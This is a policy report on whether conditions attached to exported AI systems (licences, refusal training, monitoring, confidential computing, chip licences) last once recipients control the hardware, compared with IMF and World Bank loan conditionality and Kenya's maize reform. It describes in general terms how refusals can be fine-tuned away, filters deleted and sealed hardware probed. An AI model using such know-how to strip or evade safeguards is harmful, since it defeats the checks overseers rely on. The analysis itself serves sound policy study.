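# Do Safety and Use Conditions on Exported AI Systems Survive Local Control?

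## AI exports, the conditions attached to them, and who holds control

Companies and governments that supply artificial intelligence (AI) to other countries usually attach conditions. They forbid some uses, demand security measures, restrict whom the recipient may serve, and train the software to decline certain requests. The export may be a shipment of chips, a data centre, a finished model, or network access to a model that stays on the exporter's computers.

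Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) between 2023 and 2029, about two thirds of it on data centres and related infrastructure. The NVIDIA chips in those data centres need export licences from the US Commerce Department. Microsoft says its earlier licences covered the equivalent of 21,500 NVIDIA A100 chips, and in September 2025 the department approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, with stricter safeguards. The chips run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others for customers across the country. Microsoft has also invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's national AI company. In April 2024 the two companies announced the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which is between two private companies despite its name. It binds both to US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and to "know your customer"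 checks on who is buying. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* also describes the standards as binding. Microsoft's account mentions auditing standards but no penalty for a breach.

Microsoft runs those data centres itself, so it can monitor compliance with its own conditions. Many recipients would rather have less foreign control. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in advice to the Commerce Department that most countries want American technology without depending on America, and that Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong reasons to hedge between Washington and Beijing. Such countries want local control, meaning the power to decide where a system runs, who uses it, when it is updated and whether anyone retrains it. Governments are already making deals that depend on whether an exporter's conditions last once the recipient has that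 power. The Commerce Department has chosen the first 33 packages for its own AI export programme, according to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), a report by the Chinese newswire 财联社.

### Weights, training and updates

A modern AI model is a very large network of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model. They fit in a set of files, and anyone with a usable copy and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer.

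AI models are trained in stages that differ enormously in cost. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage that uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In fine-tuning, which comes later, someone trains the finished model further on a smaller body of data, such as a collection of radiological images, to change how it behaves. This can be very cheap. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with a stronger model. So a recipient that could never have afforded to build a model may well be able to afford to change it.

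Refusal training is fine-tuning in which the developer rewards the model for declining, for example, a request for help with a weapon, and penalises it for complying. The resulting changes are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. An exporter therefore cannot lock the refusal behaviour separately, and a person who holds the weights can train the model to comply instead. Bengio and colleagues list this among the ways users strip safeguards from downloaded models.

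Some safeguards are part of the system around a model rather than the model itself. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Such a system may include a filter that reads each request and answer and blocks harmful ones. The recipient does not get this filter if the exporter hands over only the model's weights, and can delete it if the exporter supplies it as ordinary code.

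Updates are later changes to the weights or to the surrounding software. When all customers use a model through the exporter's servers, a single fix reaches all of them. Developers of downloadable models can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. A recipient that controls updates can reject one that adds a restriction it never agreed to, but doing so may also leave a security hole open.

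### Kinds of condition

It helps to sort conditions by what is supposed to make the recipient comply. There are four possibilities.

The most familiar conditions are written terms of use, which list what the recipient may not do. The licence for Meta's downloadable Llama models contains such terms, as does the agreement between Microsoft and G42. These terms do not physically prevent a breach, but they work when the exporter can detect one and penalise it heavily.

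Unlike a contract, behaviour trained into a model works without anyone having to detect or penalise a breach. A model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them even offline, and even for a user who has never read the licence. This advantage lasts as long as nobody retrains the model or finds a way of phrasing the request that gets around its training.

Technical locks and monitoring are the measures an exporter builds around a model to watch or stop it, including filters, usage logs, encryption, alarms for abnormal activity, and remote shutdown. Bengio and colleagues call these measures versatile and often effective against unintentional harm, but imperfect against people who try to defeat them. Most of them require the exporter, or someone it trusts, to keep some control over the running system.

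Duties tied to future supply require the recipient to check its customers or file reports to keep receiving chips, services or updates. For example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule issued in November, requires data centres abroad to investigate their customers, including any ownership by people in a group of countries that contains China. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Department also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and new licence requirements on chips. These threats all concern future trade, so they will put heavy pressure on a country that plans to expand its data centres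 every year and much less on one that already has the chips it needs.

Real deals combine the four kinds of condition. Microsoft's arrangement in the UAE includes a written agreement, models trained to refuse some requests, data centres run by the exporter, and chip licences issued in batches. The combination makes it hard to tell afterwards which condition prevented misuse. If a customer in Abu Dhabi never misuses a model, the reason could be the contract, the refusals, the monitoring or the hope of more chips, or the customer may never have planned to misuse it.

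### Who can see, update, retrain and switch off

Which conditions can survive local control depends heavily on where the model's weights are and who administers the machine that runs them. Most exports follow one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can see the use? | Who can push an update? | Who can retrain the model? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model: runs on the exporter's computers, and the recipient connects over a network | Exporter | Exporter | Exporter; the recipient only through tools the exporter offers | Exporter |
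| Data centre in the recipient's country, run by the exporter | Exporter, at least as to who the customers are and their basic patterns of use | Exporter | Exporter; the recipient only through tools the exporter offers | Exporter; also the host state, by closing or seizing the site |
| Sealed weights on the recipient's hardware | Recipient; the exporter does not see inputs or outputs | Exporter, as long as it manages the software | Exporter; the recipient only through tools the exporter offers | Recipient, by cutting the power; also the exporter, if the machine must stay in contact with it |
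| Weights the recipient can copy and change | Recipient | Recipient; the exporter can only offer one | Recipient | Recipient; the exporter cannot recall copies |

The hosted model and the exporter-run data centre look almost the same in the table. In both, the company that administers the machines can check customers' identities, keep records of basic usage and revoke access. IFP recommends American-operated cloud services to the Commerce Department for these reasons, and warns that an exporter who sells chips outright gives up visibility and control once the chips cross the border. IFP is arguing for one export model over another, but that hardly matters here because the mechanism is simple enough: an exporter that has sold its chips has no customer account to close.

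A data centre in Jakarta or Abu Dhabi is subject to local courts and police, and the host government can order it shut or take it over. Investors treat this as a risk, and IFP notes that the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, sells insurance against expropriation. A government that seized the site would gain the hardware, but it might not gain a working service without the exporter's staff and passwords.

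At the bottom of the table, the exporter has no control left. Websites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters casual misusers, but anyone who saved a copy still has it. Theft would also leave the exporter without control. An exporter that stores its best model weights abroad has to account for that risk, even though no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025.

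### Confidential computing

The arrangement in the third row of the table uses confidential computing and seems to give both sides what they want. The recipient owns the machine and keeps its data at home, while the exporter keeps the weights secret.

Computers routinely encrypt data on disk and in transit but decrypt it in memory to work on it, and the machine's administrator can normally read it there. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor encrypt a section of memory and isolate it from the rest of the machine, including the owner's own administrators. In the process NVIDIA describes, the developer encrypts the model's weights before delivery. When the customer's machine starts up, it produces evidence of exactly which hardware and software it is running, a step called remote attestation. A separate service compares this evidence with the approved configuration and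 releases the decryption key only if the two match. The protected program can then read the weights, but only inside the protected memory. The developer doesn't see the customer's questions or the model's answers.

Google sells a product of this sort. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes an arrangement in which the customer buys and maintains the hardware, and Google supplies, installs and manages the software that runs its Gemini models. The hardware has to be a particular Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, and a Google technician sets it up on site. The server must stay constantly connected to Google over the internet. According to the overview, the protected environment shuts down if the connection is lost for more than 30 minutes and stays down until it is restored, so the customer owns the server but cannot keep running the model without Google's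 consent.

That off switch works only while the machine has a network connection. Shirodkar (2025), the head of Google's on-premises business, describes the underlying platform as available in connected and "air-gapped" versions, the latter with no link to the outside. Governments with secrets to protect tend to prefer air-gapped systems. The weights can stay sealed on an isolated machine, but the exporter cannot stop the model remotely and would have to rely on something built in beforehand, such as a key that expires.

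Cohere's *Security Model*, which the Canadian AI company published for its own encrypted service, lists the seal's remaining weaknesses. An attacker may infer secrets from timing or from traces in the processor's cache, or may open the hardware and probe the chip. These attacks are difficult, and a bank is unlikely to try them on its own server. An intelligence service with a laboratory is more likely to try them, and in the exports at issue here a state may own the hardware. Developers are still interested in the technique. Anthropic and the security firm Irregular have published design principles for such systems, which are meant to protect both model weights and users' data.

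Sealing has mixed effects on an exporter's conditions. It guards against copying, and against retraining by anyone who would need to read the weights, so the model's refusals have a good chance of lasting. But the exporter can no longer see what people ask the model to do, so a written ban on, for instance, surveillance of journalists goes unchecked unless the exporter puts a filter inside the sealed environment. Fine-tuning is another gap. In *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, Buck promises customers that their prompts and fine-tuning data will stay encrypted, hidden even from the infrastructure's operators. An exporter that allows fine-tuning on those terms may not know what the customer is teaching the model.

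### How a conditional loan works

AI exports on this scale began only a few years ago, so it is too early to tell how their conditions hold up over time. Conditions on loans to governments have a much longer record. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries struggling to make international payments, has always asked borrowers to change their policies, a practice called conditionality. It wrote its first guidelines on conditionality in 1968 and its current ones in 2002. Its latest review, the *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025), covers 132 programmes that its Executive Board approved between 2018 and 2024. The World Bank also lends against agreed policies, and evaluators at both institutions have counted the conditions that borrowers met and those that lasted.

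To get an IMF loan, a government first negotiates a programme with IMF staff and sets it out in a letter of intent, usually with a longer memorandum on its economic policies. The IMF's Board withholds approval until the government has taken certain "prior actions", which might include a tax measure or a plan to restructure the banks. After approval, the IMF pays the loan in instalments, or tranches, and each later tranche depends on how the programme is going.

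The IMF tracks a borrower's compliance in two main ways. Quantitative performance criteria are numerical targets, such as a ceiling on government borrowing from the central bank. Structural benchmarks are reforms of laws or institutions, which are often hard to measure. The IMF's Board reviews progress, normally every six months, and completes a review only if it believes the programme is still on track. In September 2026, for example, the IMF (2026) announced that the Board had completed the fourth review of a 40-month loan to Liberia.

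A government can miss a target without ending the programme. If it breaches a performance criterion, such as a ceiling on borrowing, the Board can grant a waiver, provided that it expects the programme to succeed anyway, because the breach was small or temporary or because the government is correcting it. A missed structural benchmark, such as a reform of procurement law, does not require a waiver; the Board weighs the failure along with everything else at the next review. The IMF once had structural performance criteria as well, under which a government's failure to carry out a reform could by itself hold up a payment. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018) records their abolition.

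Under the IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality*, a loan arrangement is a decision of the Board, not a contract or an international agreement, and staff must keep contractual language out of the documents. The IMF therefore has no treaty to invoke if a government breaks a promise of reform, but it can withhold the next tranche. After the last tranche, its leverage depends on the borrower's reputation and the likelihood that the borrower will return for another loan, because the guidelines require the IMF to consider past performance when setting new conditions. The guidelines also treat national "ownership" as crucial, which in practice means support for the reform among the people in the country who have to carry it out and will still be there after the IMF's funding ends.

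Loans are a useful comparison for AI exports because in both cases an outsider sets terms that a sovereign recipient is supposed to keep after it has received the benefit. Some of the mechanisms are also similar. Chip licences issued in batches work rather like loan tranches, and security work required before a licence is granted is in effect a prior action. Downloadable weights resemble a loan that the lender pays out in full on the first day. The comparison has limits, most obviously that a copied model is not used up as money is.

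### Three outcomes

Loans and AI exports can share one vocabulary for what becomes of a condition.

A condition is implemented if the recipient does what it requires, the condition achieves its purpose, and both are still true when someone checks. For example, a government that promised to stop fixing grain prices has implemented that condition if it has stopped and traders now set the price. For a model that arrived with refusal training, the condition is implemented if the version people actually use still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse.

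A reversal happens when the recipient meets a condition and later undoes it. For example, a government might bring back price controls after receiving the final tranche of funding, or a ministry's engineers might fine-tune away a model's refusals a month after installation. A check made only at delivery would miss these reversals, so a finding of "implemented" needs a date.

A condition is met only on paper when the recipient satisfies its wording but not its purpose. This happens when a parliament creates an anti-corruption agency but gives it no budget, or when a data centre operator collects an identity document from each customer but never checks who owns the shell company that signed up. Paper compliance is the hardest of the three to detect, because the documents an inspector asks for are all in order.

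Recipients sometimes refuse to implement the conditions, or never get round to it. Lenders and exporters usually notice such open failures and can respond by withholding whatever they have not yet delivered. Telling real implementation from the other two outcomes requires seeing what happens inside the recipient's country, month after month. An exporter that runs the data centre can see at least part of this, but one whose model runs on a ministry's own servers, with weights the ministry can copy, sees only what the ministry chooses to show it.

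## IMF and World Bank loan conditions: how many were met and how many lasted

Much of the evidence on compliance with loan conditions comes from a single 2007 evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. The Office defined structural conditions as all conditions other than numerical financial targets. It drew 7,139 of them from the database the IMF uses to track its programmes, covering 216 programmes in 94 countries between 1995 and 2004. Programmes averaged about 17 structural conditions a year. Half of the conditions were benchmarks, about 30% were prior actions, and 20% were structural performance criteria, a strict type that the IMF has since abolished.

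The database recorded whether a government had met a condition, but not whether doing so mattered. The evaluators therefore looked more closely at 43 programmes from 1999 to 2003, 30 picked at random and 13 chosen to represent a range of countries. They graded 1,306 conditions by "structural depth", meaning how much would change, and for how long, if the government complied.

The evaluators gave the lowest grade to plans, announcements and draft laws, such as Croatia's promise to submit a labour law to parliament. The middle grade went to one-off measures, such as Côte d'Ivoire's audit of its civil servants or a single change to a controlled price. The top grade was for changes that would last without further action, such as the sale of the Uganda Development Bank or the passage of Colombia's fiscal responsibility law. Only 58 of the 1,306 conditions, about 4%, received the top grade, while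 43% had little or no depth. The evaluators tended to choose the higher grade in doubtful cases. Their most debatable choice was to give bills sent to parliament the lowest grade, but moving them to the top grade would have raised its share only to about 10%.

So most conditions asked for things that a government could do without changing much, which makes the compliance figures more striking.

### How many conditions governments met

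Of the 906 graded structural conditions that were not prior actions, governments met 54% on time. The rate in the full database was similar. The rate varies considerably depending on what is counted.

| Conditions counted | Share met on time |
|---|---|
| Structural conditions, without prior actions | 54% |
| The same, plus prior actions | About two thirds |
| Structural conditions without prior actions, plus those in programmes that went off track | Less than half |
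| Structural conditions in the IMF's core fields, such as tax, budgeting and banking | 58% |
| Structural conditions in other fields, such as privatisation | 43% |
| Structural conditions that would bring lasting change | 32% |
| Numerical targets for the budget, credit and the like | Over 80% |

Counting prior actions raises the compliance rate because a loan or review does not normally go through until governments have met them. If prior actions make up 30% of conditions and governments meet all of them, plus 54% of the rest, the overall rate is 68%. Including abandoned programmes lowers the rate, but the main count leaves them out, even though compliance was probably worst there. The lowest of the three overall figures seems the fairest measure of whether recipients keep conditions once they have begun to receive the benefit, because it excludes prior actions and includes abandoned programmes.

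The 32% figure for lasting change is uncertain because it rests on just 44 conditions, of which governments met 14 on time. If those 44 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 20% and 47%. Even the top of that range is below the overall average, so the gap is probably real. The count of 14 may matter more than the rate, because it means that fewer than 2% of all 906 conditions both promised lasting change and were met on time.

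Apart from those few deep conditions, governments met the easy conditions about as often as the harder ones. They met 53% of conditions with little or no depth, such as writing plans, and 56% of those with limited depth, such as carrying out one-off measures. The evaluators found this surprising, since one would expect governments to put off the harder ones.

Legal force also made little difference to compliance. Governments met structural performance criteria, which required a waiver if missed, at nearly the same rate as benchmarks. Part of the reason may be that the IMF used the criteria for harder reforms, but the evaluators also found it using almost identical conditions as criteria in some programmes and as benchmarks in others.

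Compliance depended more on who had to carry out the conditions than on how many there were. It was higher in areas run directly by the finance ministry and central bank, which had also negotiated the loan. It fell as a programme covered more sectors, but not as the number of conditions rose. Romania had 46 structural conditions per programme year, and its officials told the evaluators that neither the number nor the detail had been a problem. Compliance rates ranged from about 80% in Brazil, Guinea and Mozambique to less than a third in Croatia, Ecuador and Tajikistan.

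Governments eventually met about half of the missed conditions late or in part, so a missed deadline was not always a refusal. Until 2001 the database did not distinguish late from partial compliance, so nobody can say how many of these reforms governments completed.

Some of the late successes came after the IMF required a condition to be met just before a payment. In Ghana, a performance criterion required the government to offer the Produce Buying Company, a cocoa business, for sale. The government missed the deadline but complied after the IMF made the same demand a prior action for a review. The same happened with Ghana's Tema Oil Refinery and with the bidding for Madagascar's cotton company. The extra time may have helped, as well as the threat of losing the money. In both Ghanaian cases, the condition required the government only to offer the company for sale, not to sell it.

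### What happened after the programmes

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office checked whether reforms lasted in the sectors covered by the conditions in the 43 programmes. Its evaluators read what IMF staff wrote after each programme ended, including the report on the country's next regular economic review, to see whether the government had taken further steps in the same direction. If meeting a condition had already completed the reform, as can happen with a privatisation, they checked whether the reform had since been reversed.

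Reform continued in about 55% of sectors, stalled in almost 40% and went backwards in slightly more than 5%. The 55% is too high, as the evaluators acknowledged, because they counted later reforms in a sector even when these were unrelated to the original condition. The reversal figure does not have this problem because it refers to the specific measures that governments had taken.

Critics of conditionality have often argued that governments complied for tactical reasons and reversed the policies once they had the aid. Angela Wood and Matthew Lockwood of the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the IMF and World Bank, made this case in 1999. The evaluators' figures suggest that such reversals were fairly rare, and that reforms that disappointed usually did so because nobody took them further. But the evaluators often followed up soon after the programme, when a government hoping for another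 loan still had reason to keep its reforms, so they could easily have missed a reversal five years later. Reversals were also more common, at over 10%, in the sectors where the IMF had set its deepest conditions. The evaluators thought the IMF might have been more inclined to set such conditions where governments were unwilling or the situation was especially difficult.

The most important result is that a government's compliance with a condition barely helped predict whether reform would continue. Outcomes were almost the same whether the government had met the condition on time, met it late or in part, or not met it at all.

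The test can't establish that conditions have no effect, because it compared met conditions with unmet ones and had no matching group of sectors without conditions. It therefore couldn't show what governments would have done without the IMF's demands. A condition may have pushed a ministry to act even though it missed the deadline, in which case the comparison would understate the IMF's influence. The IMF may also have set conditions where reform was hardest, which would make them look less effective than they were.

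A simpler explanation fits the numbers at least as well. A finance minister who wants to modernise tax collection may miss the IMF's deadline but carry on with the reform, while another may issue a decree to get the money and then abandon the reform. With enough ministers of both kinds, compliance would not predict whether reforms last. The result does show that a lender cannot treat a met condition as evidence of a lasting reform.

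The evaluators also studied 13 of the countries in depth, with interviews on both sides. They judged progress satisfactory or moderately satisfactory in six and limited or absent in seven. Croatia was among the six despite its very low compliance rate. It made good progress on labour market reform while preparing to join the European Union, a much larger reward than a small IMF loan. The most progress came in Armenia, Colombia, Pakistan and Romania, where the evaluators found the strongest government ownership of the reforms. That finding is plausible, but it comes from interviews held afterwards, and officials whose reforms have worked are more likely to remember wanting them.

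### Fewer conditions, and a new kind of review

A 2018 follow-up by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that compliance had risen only modestly. Programmes between 2010 and 2017 had about six structural conditions per completed review, a third fewer than in 2003–07, although the number rose again between 2011 and 2016. A larger share of the conditions were in the IMF's core fields, where compliance had always been better, so some of the improvement may come from a change in what the IMF asked for.

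The IMF abolished structural performance criteria in 2009, which ended formal waivers for missed reforms. Borrowers welcomed the change, but the Office found little evidence that it increased ownership or reduced the stigma of borrowing. The change also makes waivers a poor measure of compliance over time, because a bank reform missed in 2005 might appear in the waiver statistics, but the same reform missed in 2015 would not.

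Counting met conditions also gives a strategy paper the same weight as a privatisation. A 2021 background paper from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, covering programmes between 2008 and 2019, addressed this by combining implementation with a condition's depth and how far it was directed at growth. IMF researchers Andritzky, Munkacsi and Wang (2021) found in *How to Gain the Most from Structural Conditionality of IMF-Supported Programs* that conditions clustered where the IMF had expertise and that programmes often left deep-rooted structural problems unaddressed. A higher compliance rate is less valuable if the lender achieved it by avoiding difficult reforms.

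In *Unimplementable by Design?* (2022), Bernhard Reinsberg, Thomas Stubbs and Alexander Kentikelenis put more of the blame on the lender. They argue that the IMF builds failure into some programmes by asking for too much, so governments fall short and need waivers. This argument and the 2007 evaluation, which found no link between the number of conditions and the share that governments met, could both be right, because adding conditions can make some failure nearly certain without making any one condition less likely to be met. For example, if a government has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten conditions, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of meeting all ten.

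Politics also affects the conditions. Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a policy brief by Tim Hirschel-Burns and Marina Zucker-Marques, draws on research finding that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders received less stringent conditions. A country with a high compliance rate may therefore have had allies on the IMF's Board and conditions that were easy to meet.

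The IMF's Board concluded the *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* on 14 September, according to Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable*. The IMF found that programmes had responded quickly to the pandemic and later shocks, and that countries which kept up their reforms had rebuilt their financial reserves. In other countries, repeated shocks and implementation failures prevented a lasting recovery. Channel Africa's report gives no compliance rate to compare with the 54%.

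The IMF has kept surprisingly poor records of what its conditions achieved, given its decades of lending. The 2007 evaluators asked for a framework linking each condition to a goal, so that someone could check the results. The IMF did begin publishing annual reports on structural conditions, but it suspended them in 2012 to save money, and in 2018 its Independent Evaluation Office still found the tracking database inaccurate and hard to use. The IMF will now introduce more systematic assessments at the end of each programme and try out a medium-term strategy that ranks reforms by priority.

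McIntire (2026), in *Memo to Silvana Tenreyro*, an open letter to the IMF's new chief economist, complains that the review addresses real questions without properly answering them. His main example is countries that keep borrowing. Pakistan had seven IMF arrangements between 1988 and 2001 and is still a large debtor. Repeat borrowing should give the IMF more leverage, since the government always has another tranche to lose. Pakistan's record suggests it can also reduce that leverage, if a government learns that a broken promise does not prevent the next loan.

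### What predicts success in World Bank loans

The IMF evaluations provide little basis for predicting, before money is committed, which governments will carry out a reform. David Dollar and Jakob Svensson addressed that question for the World Bank in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000). They studied 220 reform programmes that the Bank had supported with adjustment loans, which pay a government for changing its policies rather than for building a road or a dam. The Bank's own evaluation department had rated each programme a success or a failure, and they looked for facts that could have predicted the rating.

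A few features of domestic politics predicted the verdict correctly about 75% of the time. They included whether the government had been elected, how long it had been in office, and how politically unstable and ethnically divided the country was. Dollar and Svensson then tested the things the Bank controlled, such as the staff time it spent preparing and supervising the loan and the number of conditions it attached. Staff probably spend more time on loans that are in trouble, which would make supervision look harmful even if it helped. Dollar and Svensson adjusted for this statistically and found no relationship between the Bank's efforts and the outcome.

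They advised the Bank to get better at choosing reformers, because it could not create them. The study seriously challenges the idea that lenders can make conditions work by writing more of them or monitoring them more closely, but there are reasons to be cautious about its findings.

If two thirds of the loans in a sample succeed, someone who predicts success every time will be right two thirds of the time without knowing anything about politics, so 75% accuracy is an improvement of only about eight percentage points. The Bank also judged for itself which loans had succeeded, and an evaluator who knows that a government is unstable may judge its reforms more harshly.

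The finding about the Bank's efforts depends on the statistical adjustment. To separate the effect of supervision from the problems that prompt it, Dollar and Svensson needed factors that affect how much time staff spend on a loan but don't otherwise affect its success. Such factors are hard to find, and ones that have little influence on staff time can hide a real effect. Even if the adjustment is sound, the study can only suggest that a longer list of conditions does not help. It cannot show what would have happened without conditions, because every loan had them.

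Elections and years in office also measure ownership only indirectly and rather crudely, because a newly elected government may dislike a reform and a long-standing autocracy may want it badly. A lender that chose borrowers this way would turn away some governments that would have met their loan conditions.

### The case for conditions

Governments met over 80% of the numerical targets, compared with about half of the structural conditions in the same period. This supports the case for conditionality. An outsider can evidently get a sovereign state to do quite painful things, such as limiting its borrowing, if the demand is specific, the finance ministry can carry it out, and someone checks the number before the next payment.

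Recent programmes show the same split. MyJoyOnline's *Ghana's performance broadly satisfactory, faces downside risks to economy* reports that Ghana met all its numerical targets for the fifth review of its current loan, while some structural reforms ran late. In the IMF's *Arab Republic of Egypt* (2026), staff credit tight budgets and a flexible exchange rate with restoring stability, but say the sale of state assets has stalled. Egypt also asked the IMF to waive one performance criterion and change others. Because the IMF can change its targets, a country may be complying with a figure that has already been relaxed.

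The 80% rate for numerical targets is evidence only that governments comply while they are still receiving the money. A ceiling on central bank lending, for example, applies on a test date, so a government that respects it in December has met the condition, whatever it does after the programme ends. Nobody has applied to these targets the durability test that the 2007 evaluators used for structural reforms.

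A second defence is that programmes work better than their lists of conditions. The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) found that three quarters of programmes running between September 2011 and the end of 2017 achieved at least some success in resolving the borrower's payments problems and supporting growth. It described the implementation of structural conditions as relatively strong, though with more delays than before. However, IMF staff were grading the IMF's own programmes, and "some success" is a low bar. They also reported that fewer programmes reached completion, which they took as a sign of weakening ownership, and that staff had overestimated the benefits of structural reforms.

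Conditions can also be useful without causing reform. Lenders can use them to decide when to stop paying, and the 2007 evaluators found that they worked well as signals to other donors, who used IMF programmes to decide on debt relief. Some ministers asked for particular conditions to strengthen their position against colleagues at home. Such a condition helps one side of a dispute within the government, and its survival depends on whether that side stays in power.

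The IMF's *Operational Guidance Note on Program Design and Conditionality* (2024) advises staff to set deeper and better-tailored conditions and to help strengthen the authorities' ownership of programs. In Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era of structural adjustment"* (2026), however, its adviser Nabil Abdo objects that early, heavy spending cuts burden ordinary people. If Abdo is right, citizens may be better off when their government lets such a condition lapse.

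## Kenya's maize market: a reform agreed, reversed and agreed again

The IMF's evaluators found few outright reversals, but they often checked soon after a programme ended. Kenya's maize market can be followed for much longer. From 1980 the World Bank repeatedly lent to Kenya on condition that it free the maize trade, and the case became a standard example of a government borrowing several times on the same promise. In the same years Kenya removed its price controls, which lenders also wanted, and did not bring them back.

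### Who gained from the cereals board

Maize supplies about 45% of the calories in an average Kenyan household, and over 90% of farmers grow it, as Meilink reports in *Maize Marketing in Kenya, 1976-1996* (1999). From 1979 a state body, the National Cereals and Produce Board, had a legal monopoly on buying, distributing and importing maize. The government set the price at every stage from farm to shop. To protect the monopoly, it also required a permit from anyone moving more than two 90-kilogram bags across a district boundary.

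Lenders wanted Kenya to end both the monopoly and the limits on moving maize. Private merchants would run the domestic trade at market prices, while the board would keep a small emergency reserve and buy maize only when prices fell very low.

Large farmers did best under the old system. O'Brien and Ryan (1999) report in *Aid and Reform in Africa*, the World Bank's case study of Kenya, that the board guaranteed them a high price and tried to pay promptly to keep their political support. Small farmers could wait months for their money, and some had to pay a bribe or sell cheaply to a larger neighbour. Swamy (1994) notes in *Kenya*, an earlier World Bank study, that officials also profited from issuing movement permits. The government subsidised maize for the towns, but Meilink found that the retail price still rose faster than inflation.

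The board's staff tripled between 1980 and 1987, partly because some donors paid for its expansion while the World Bank and the US aid agency were trying to shrink it. By 1987 its debts had reached 5% of Kenya's GDP.

Many Kenyan officials wanted change too. At least seven commissions since 1942 had recommended a smaller role for the state, and freeing the grain market became official policy in 1979. But any government had to choose between farmers who wanted high prices and urban workers who wanted cheap food. *The political economy of maize in East Africa, 1900-2020* (Frankema, de Haas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments across the region avoided that choice for decades, before and after independence.

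### Promises and reversals from 1980 to 1998

O'Brien and Ryan, Swamy and Meilink between them date the main events.

| Date | What lenders did | What happened to the maize trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | The Bank lent $55 million, partly to support grain market reform | Little changed |
| 1982 | The Bank lent $130.9 million and asked for a review of maize marketing | The government missed the deadline for acting on the review |
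| 1984 | The Bank released a delayed $50 million of the 1982 loan | The government complied on paper and later reimposed controls |
| 1986 | The Bank lent $40 million and asked Kenya to restructure the board | The restructuring did not happen |
| 1988 | The European Community began funding a cereals reform programme | The movement limit rose from 2 bags to 10, and the government took on the board's debts |
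| 1991 | The Bank agreed to lend $75 million and asked Kenya to free maize movements in steps; donors suspended aid in November | The limit rose to 44 bags in April, but the board revoked the change in July |
| 1992 | The Bank cancelled the second tranche of the 1991 loan | The limit rose again, to 88 bags, before the president banned movements in the autumn |
| 1993 | Lenders resumed aid from the middle of the year | The government lifted the ban and in December decided to free the trade fully |
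| 1996 | The IMF and the Bank agreed new loans | The board was still setting a price and buying maize |
| 1997–98 | The IMF suspended its loan and the Bank cancelled the rest of its own | Reform of the farm boards remained incomplete |

The higher limits seem to have helped while they lasted. Preliminary evidence from 1988 to 1991 suggested that private traders were evening out prices between regions and taking lower margins than the board did.

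The suspension of November 1991 withheld over $400 million in balance-of-payments support, which is money for a country's general import and budget needs. It did not affect project aid or emergency relief. Maize was a small part of the dispute, since donors also objected to corruption, the lack of multi-party democracy and the slow pace of reform in general.

In the autumn of 1992 President Daniel arap Moi banned maize movements, citing the risk of a worsening drought. The drought was severe, but Kenya's first genuine multi-party election was also weeks away. The government also raised the board's buying price to 110% of the cost of imported maize. The Bank responded by cancelling $33 million that donors had already frozen, so Kenya lost little that it could have expected soon.

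In March 1993 the government announced that it would abandon much of its reform programme. Prices were then rising at an annual rate of about 100%. By May the government had changed course and reached an agreement with the IMF. Swamy thought that donors had held firm, perhaps for the first time, and that this had put economic mismanagement on the agenda. O'Brien and Ryan were less impressed, because the government had taken a year and a half to respond. The suspension of aid coincided with a financial crisis, so it is hard to say how much the suspension contributed to the change.

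Some of the maize reform lasted. Private traders entered the market, and urban flour prices fell considerably, largely because millers had to compete. But after an excellent harvest, the price of a bag of maize dropped from 1,400 shillings in June 1994 to 400 in January 1995. Farmers protested, and the government told the board to buy more maize, at a cost of about three billion shillings. Moi promised donors that the board would become fully commercial by the end of 1996, but Meilink found it was still far from that.

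### How Kenya met a condition in letter only

The 1982 loan shows how a borrower could receive a tranche without delivering the reform. Earlier demands for liberalisation had failed, so the Bank and the government agreed that Kenya "would undertake a review of maize marketing and implement its recommendations". Nobody could know in July 1982 what the review would recommend, so the loan depended on a reform that Kenya could still weaken.

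When the second tranche fell due, the government had not done what it had agreed to. The Bank withheld $50 million for nine months, then released it in return for an assurance that the government would comply. The government complied, but "only to the letter", as O'Brien and Ryan put it, and later brought the controls back. The Bank did, however, drop its plans for a third loan of this kind.

Swamy found that the Bank had released other tranches when Kenya met conditions "in letter but not in spirit". For example, Kenya created an auction market for government debt, but financial institutions typically bought most of the debt by prior arrangement. Officials could also still delay or refuse import licences that were supposed to be automatic.

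The later maize conditions were not much firmer. Before releasing the second tranche of the 1991 loan, the Bank wanted two finished studies of fertiliser supply, a food security plan and a drought contingency plan. A ministry could produce all four documents without allowing any more maize to move between districts.

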